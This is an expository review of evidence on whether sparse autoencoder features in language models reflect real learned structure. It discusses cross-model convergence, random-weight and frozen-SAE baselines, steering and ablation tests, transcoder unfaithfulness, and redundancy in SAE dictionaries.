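Features that recur across models may do so because the models describe the same world. Huh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that image models and text models represent things more and more alike as the models grow and their training improves. From this, Trott predicts that large models trained on a lot of data may also arrive at similar mechanisms.

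*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares the representations of different models, with and without SAEs. The researchers gave the models paired data, such as an image for one and its matching text for another. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours within each model and counted how many the models shared. The overlap was usually higher for TopK SAE activations than for the original representations, most clearly between models of different modalities, though it was lower for some pairs of image models. The higher overlap suggests that what the models share lies in a limited number of directions, and that much of what the SAE discards is specific to one model.

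The other explanation is that the models were trained on the same text. The "pone" latents are among the best-matched pairs that Bricken and colleagues describe, with an activation correlation of 0.98, but they exist because the Pile contains an extraordinary number of citations of one publisher's journals. The latent fires on 0.02% of all tokens. Even a very capable model would not need it if it were trained on novels instead.

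Shared tokenization can have the same effect. One of the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found responds to digits and predicts that the next token will not be a digit. They trace this to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. Learning this distinction would help any model with that tokenizer predict the next token. Lan and colleagues matched latents token by token, so they could compare only models that share a tokenizer.

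Most of the evidence on SAE features can't distinguish between the two explanations. The transformers that Bricken and colleagues compared were trained on identical data, as were the Pythia models. Agreement between image and text models is harder to attribute to shared data, but people decide which pictures to take and what to write about them, so both kinds of model may converge on what people find worth recording, which is only part of the world. Trott cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. This result rules out shared sentences as the cause, but not shared subject matter.

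To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could train pairs of models whose corpora overlap by 100%, 50% and 0%, keeping the amount of text, subjects covered and model design fixed. They would need several SAEs per model as a baseline. If shared documents cause the convergence, the match rate should fall as the overlap shrinks, and latents like "pone" should lose their matches first. If structure in the world causes it, a core of features should still match at zero overlap.

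A sharper test would be to retrain the model with selected text removed. For example, one could delete every passage that states where cities are, including maps, gazetteers and encyclopaedia entries, but keep travel stories from which a model could infer their locations. If a latitude feature reappeared in the retrained model and was accurate even for cities the stories mention only in passing, it would be hard to explain as copied text. An untrained model, used as a control, should fail the same test.

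## Why a stable feature may still be meaningless

A latent that reappears in every run may come from the model, or from the text, training objective or labelling procedure that the runs share. More runs of the same kind can't separate these causes, so researchers need controls that remove them one at a time.

| Possible reason a latent recurs | Control | Result that counts against the latent |
|---|---|---|
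| The input text contains the pattern | Train an SAE on the same model with random weights | An equivalent latent appears there too |
| The SAE's objective and size favour it | Fix part of the SAE at random values | The partly random SAE does just as well |
| The labelling procedure repeats a mistake | Test the label on near misses and weak activations | The latent fires where the label doesn't apply |
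| The activations contain the pattern, but the model doesn't use it | Remove or add the latent and measure several behaviours | Nothing changes, or everything does |

### Readable latents from untrained models

A language model with random weights hasn't learned any concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on such models anyway and found that many of the latents got good labels. They compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

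- the ordinary trained model
- the "step 0" model, with the weights Pythia had before training began
- a model whose weights are all random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar model that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) and the matrix that turns final activations into token predictions
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that a word looks different each time it occurs

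They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on 100 million tokens of web text and used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE. They scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the score curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The randomised versions of the smallest models got lower label scores. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

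Untrained models can produce readable latents because random weights scramble the input without erasing its structure. Suppose each input vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths *z*. An SAE can find those new directions even though the model has learned nothing. Transformers also have nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the data even sparser in toy experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

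In one of their examples, a latent in the step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches or running shoes. In another, a latent in a randomised version that kept its embeddings fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Its label describes nouns and adjectives for places, people, organisations and concepts, but doesn't mention the shared letters.

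One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activations over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Entropy is a rough measure of abstraction, but it shows a difference between trained and randomised models that the average label score misses.

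*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used a randomly weighted GPT-2 to show that the seed test also separates the two cases. But that result is about whole dictionaries, and a particular latent for one common word may still recur in a trained model because the word is common. To check, one could train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and look for a latent that fires on the same tokens. If there is one, the firing pattern is not evidence of anything the model learned.

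### SAEs with parts frozen at random

Another control uses a trained model but stops part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed, and the second had a random encoder that stayed fixed. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

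| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent. Guessing gets 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers swap latents between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". The score averages how often the intended fact, such as the country, changes and how often other facts, such as the language, stay the same. On a separate test of labels, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

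Fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them is somewhat too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. The frozen encoder did poorly on the label test, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. This makes sense because the encoder determines when a latent fires, which is what a label describes. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn useful firing patterns.

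An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5 on the editing test, scoring 0 on the intended fact and 1 on the others, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than no edit. At layer 19, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones 0.49 to 0.51. These scores are all so close to 0.5 that the test shows very little at that layer.

The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss because it shows that an SAE can do well on the editing test with directions that have barely moved from where they started. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, so these SAEs aren't truly random. But when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves at most 10%, the editing score was still 0.68.

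Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE reconstructed the data well, explaining 71% of the variance, but missed most of the features. TopK recovered 43% of them, and the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all among the most common.

### Removing a feature, adding it and checking the rest

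Even a well-labelled latent may track something the model represents but never uses. Researchers test for this by intervening on the latent and observing the output. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features by standards borrowed from other sciences, distinguishes necessity, sufficiency and specificity. For a latent labelled "deception", removing it should make the model less deceptive, and adding it should do the opposite. Neither change should affect fluency or the handling of sarcasm and fiction, and removing a neighbouring latent should not have the same effect on deception. According to the page, researchers rarely check for side effects and often add a latent at five to ten times its usual strength, which may push the model into states it never normally enters.

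The method of removal matters too. If researchers set a latent to zero and give the model the SAE's reconstruction, they also remove everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that avoids this by changing the original activation directly:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here *z* and *z′* are the latent activations before and after the edit. In the earlier example with three latents, the activation (1.5, 0.866) contained features 1 and 2, but the SAE reconstructed it as (1.5, 0). Setting latent 1 to zero in the reconstruction gives (0, 0), which removes both features. The formula gives (0, 0.866), which keeps the part missing from the reconstruction. Researchers should also shift the activation equally far in an unrelated direction, since any large enough shift can change the output.

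A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature. A two-unit model can illustrate a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. The first unit is 1 or −1 depending on a concept but has no connection to the output. The second unit controls the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher takes an input with activation (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of an input with activation (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the output changes even though the concept never affects it when the model runs normally.

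Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a feature, because removing the feature may have no visible effect if the model has another route to the same answer.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested the usual claim that people can interpret SAE features and steer a model with them. They required a latent to fire reliably on a concept and, when manipulated, to change that concept's role in the output. They tried to reproduce results that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In one of Anthropic's examples, raising a "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its maximum changed the model's directions to a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

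Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results, finding interpretable latents and steering the model with them. But steering was fragile and depended on the layer, strength and context. Some latents also fired in unexpected ways, and latents on similar themes were hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so some of these failures may be specific to Llama or its public SAEs. Still, their study shows that a few successful demonstrations are poor evidence that steering will work in a new context.

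Retraining might not expose a wrong label. Suppose a latent responds to the letters "coff", but most of its strongest examples mention coffee. Every retrained SAE might learn the same latent, and a language model would probably label it "coffee" each time. Testing the latent on "coffin" and "coffer" would reveal the mistake, as would testing it on "espresso", which should activate a true coffee latent.

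### The right outputs by the wrong mechanism

Some tools are designed to describe a model's computation as well as its activations. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes a layer's input and predicts that layer's output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can predict the output accurately while computing it differently from the layer.

The layer in his example returns the absolute value of each input number, which two ReLU units can compute exactly:

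|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an extra latent that fired on *p* and output *p* directly. The original layer treats *p* like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not. Pressure towards sparsity favours this solution because it needs only one active latent for *p*, while the ordinary solution needs three. Such latents formed when *p* was repeated often enough and the pressure towards sparsity was strong enough.

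A small change to the input exposes the difference. Suppose the memorising latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and is the only latent active near *p*. At *p* its activation is 1 and the output is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the activation falls to 0.9 and so do all of the first three outputs, whereas the real layer would return 0.9, 1 and 1.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes in each input. The table of these responses is called the Jacobian, and the extra training penalty is

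‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent but left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism, and if the original model uses superposition, an exact match may not be desirable. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

The memorising latent comes from the data and the sparsity penalty. A new seed changes neither, so retraining with one would probably produce the latent again. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training data would be a better test than changing the seed.

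### Hidden polysemanticity and redundancy

Average scores can also hide problems in the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that a dictionary should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", which people can use as the basic parts of an explanation. They derive five criteria:

- no two latents represent the same concept
- the dictionary covers all the relevant concepts
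- each latent represents one concept
- no latent is dead
- only a few latents are active on each input

None of these requires a latent to reappear in another run, so a stable dictionary can fail all five.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. They ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. To test whether a latent has one meaning, they gave a language model the latent's label and three texts on which the latent fired weakly, moderately and strongly, and asked it to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six. This test is more demanding than asking whether the latent fires at all. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but so rarely that neither appears in a random test set. Given a label that mentions only Socrates, a language model would get a perfect score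 on the easier test by predicting that the latent never fires.

The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% on the ordering test, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap is statistically clear but small, and it varies by SAE type. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, while for JumpReLU the dominant latents did slightly better. "Hidden polysemanticity" therefore fairly describes a tendency in some SAEs, but it doesn't mean that most dominant latents are meaningless.

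The evidence on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents in the same dictionary as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many redundant links as active latents overall.

Some redundant latents divide one direction among different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder similarity was 0.74, but in the test text they fired 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together. On 18 prompts where neither normally fires, adding either direction raised the model's score for the next token "aim", by an average of 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other.

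Sharding can produce false matches in a stability test. If one run learned only the first of these latents and another learned only the second, comparing decoder directions would count them as the same feature, even though they fire on different words. Their encoder similarity was only 0.21, so a test that also compared encoders would reject the match.

### What the random controls leave standing

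Defenders of SAEs can reply that these results only cast doubt on particular scores. A trained SAE and a partly random one may have learned different things even if they get the same score. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained model.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests SAE quality scores on synthetic data, where the true features are known. It compares 35 trained SAEs, damaged SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect SAE built from the true features. A useful score should be much higher for the perfect SAE than for the damaged ones.

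Trained SAEs beat random dictionaries on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match related items in fields such as formal mathematics and biomedicine. The researchers committed in advance to keeping the title only if the SAE significantly beat a random dictionary of the same width on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and they kept it. On three further biomedical comparisons, the SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the correct match always came first. The random dictionary was at a slight disadvantage because 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set its sparsity. *SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a similar advantage in predictions about clinical trials. The SAE beat the random dictionary when each used 107 features, and still did when the random dictionary used 408.

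Beating a random dictionary shows that training found useful structure, but it doesn't show that any one latent has the right label or that the model uses that latent. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a scale from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation, and claims near the top require interventions. A latent is much better evidence about the model if it has no equivalent in the untrained copy, and if removing it and adding it both have the effects its label predicts, with little effect on anything else.

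The search for that latent also needs a control, because with 73,728 latents to choose from, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. Researchers should run the same search on a random dictionary, then test the best matches from both dictionaries on text not used to select them.
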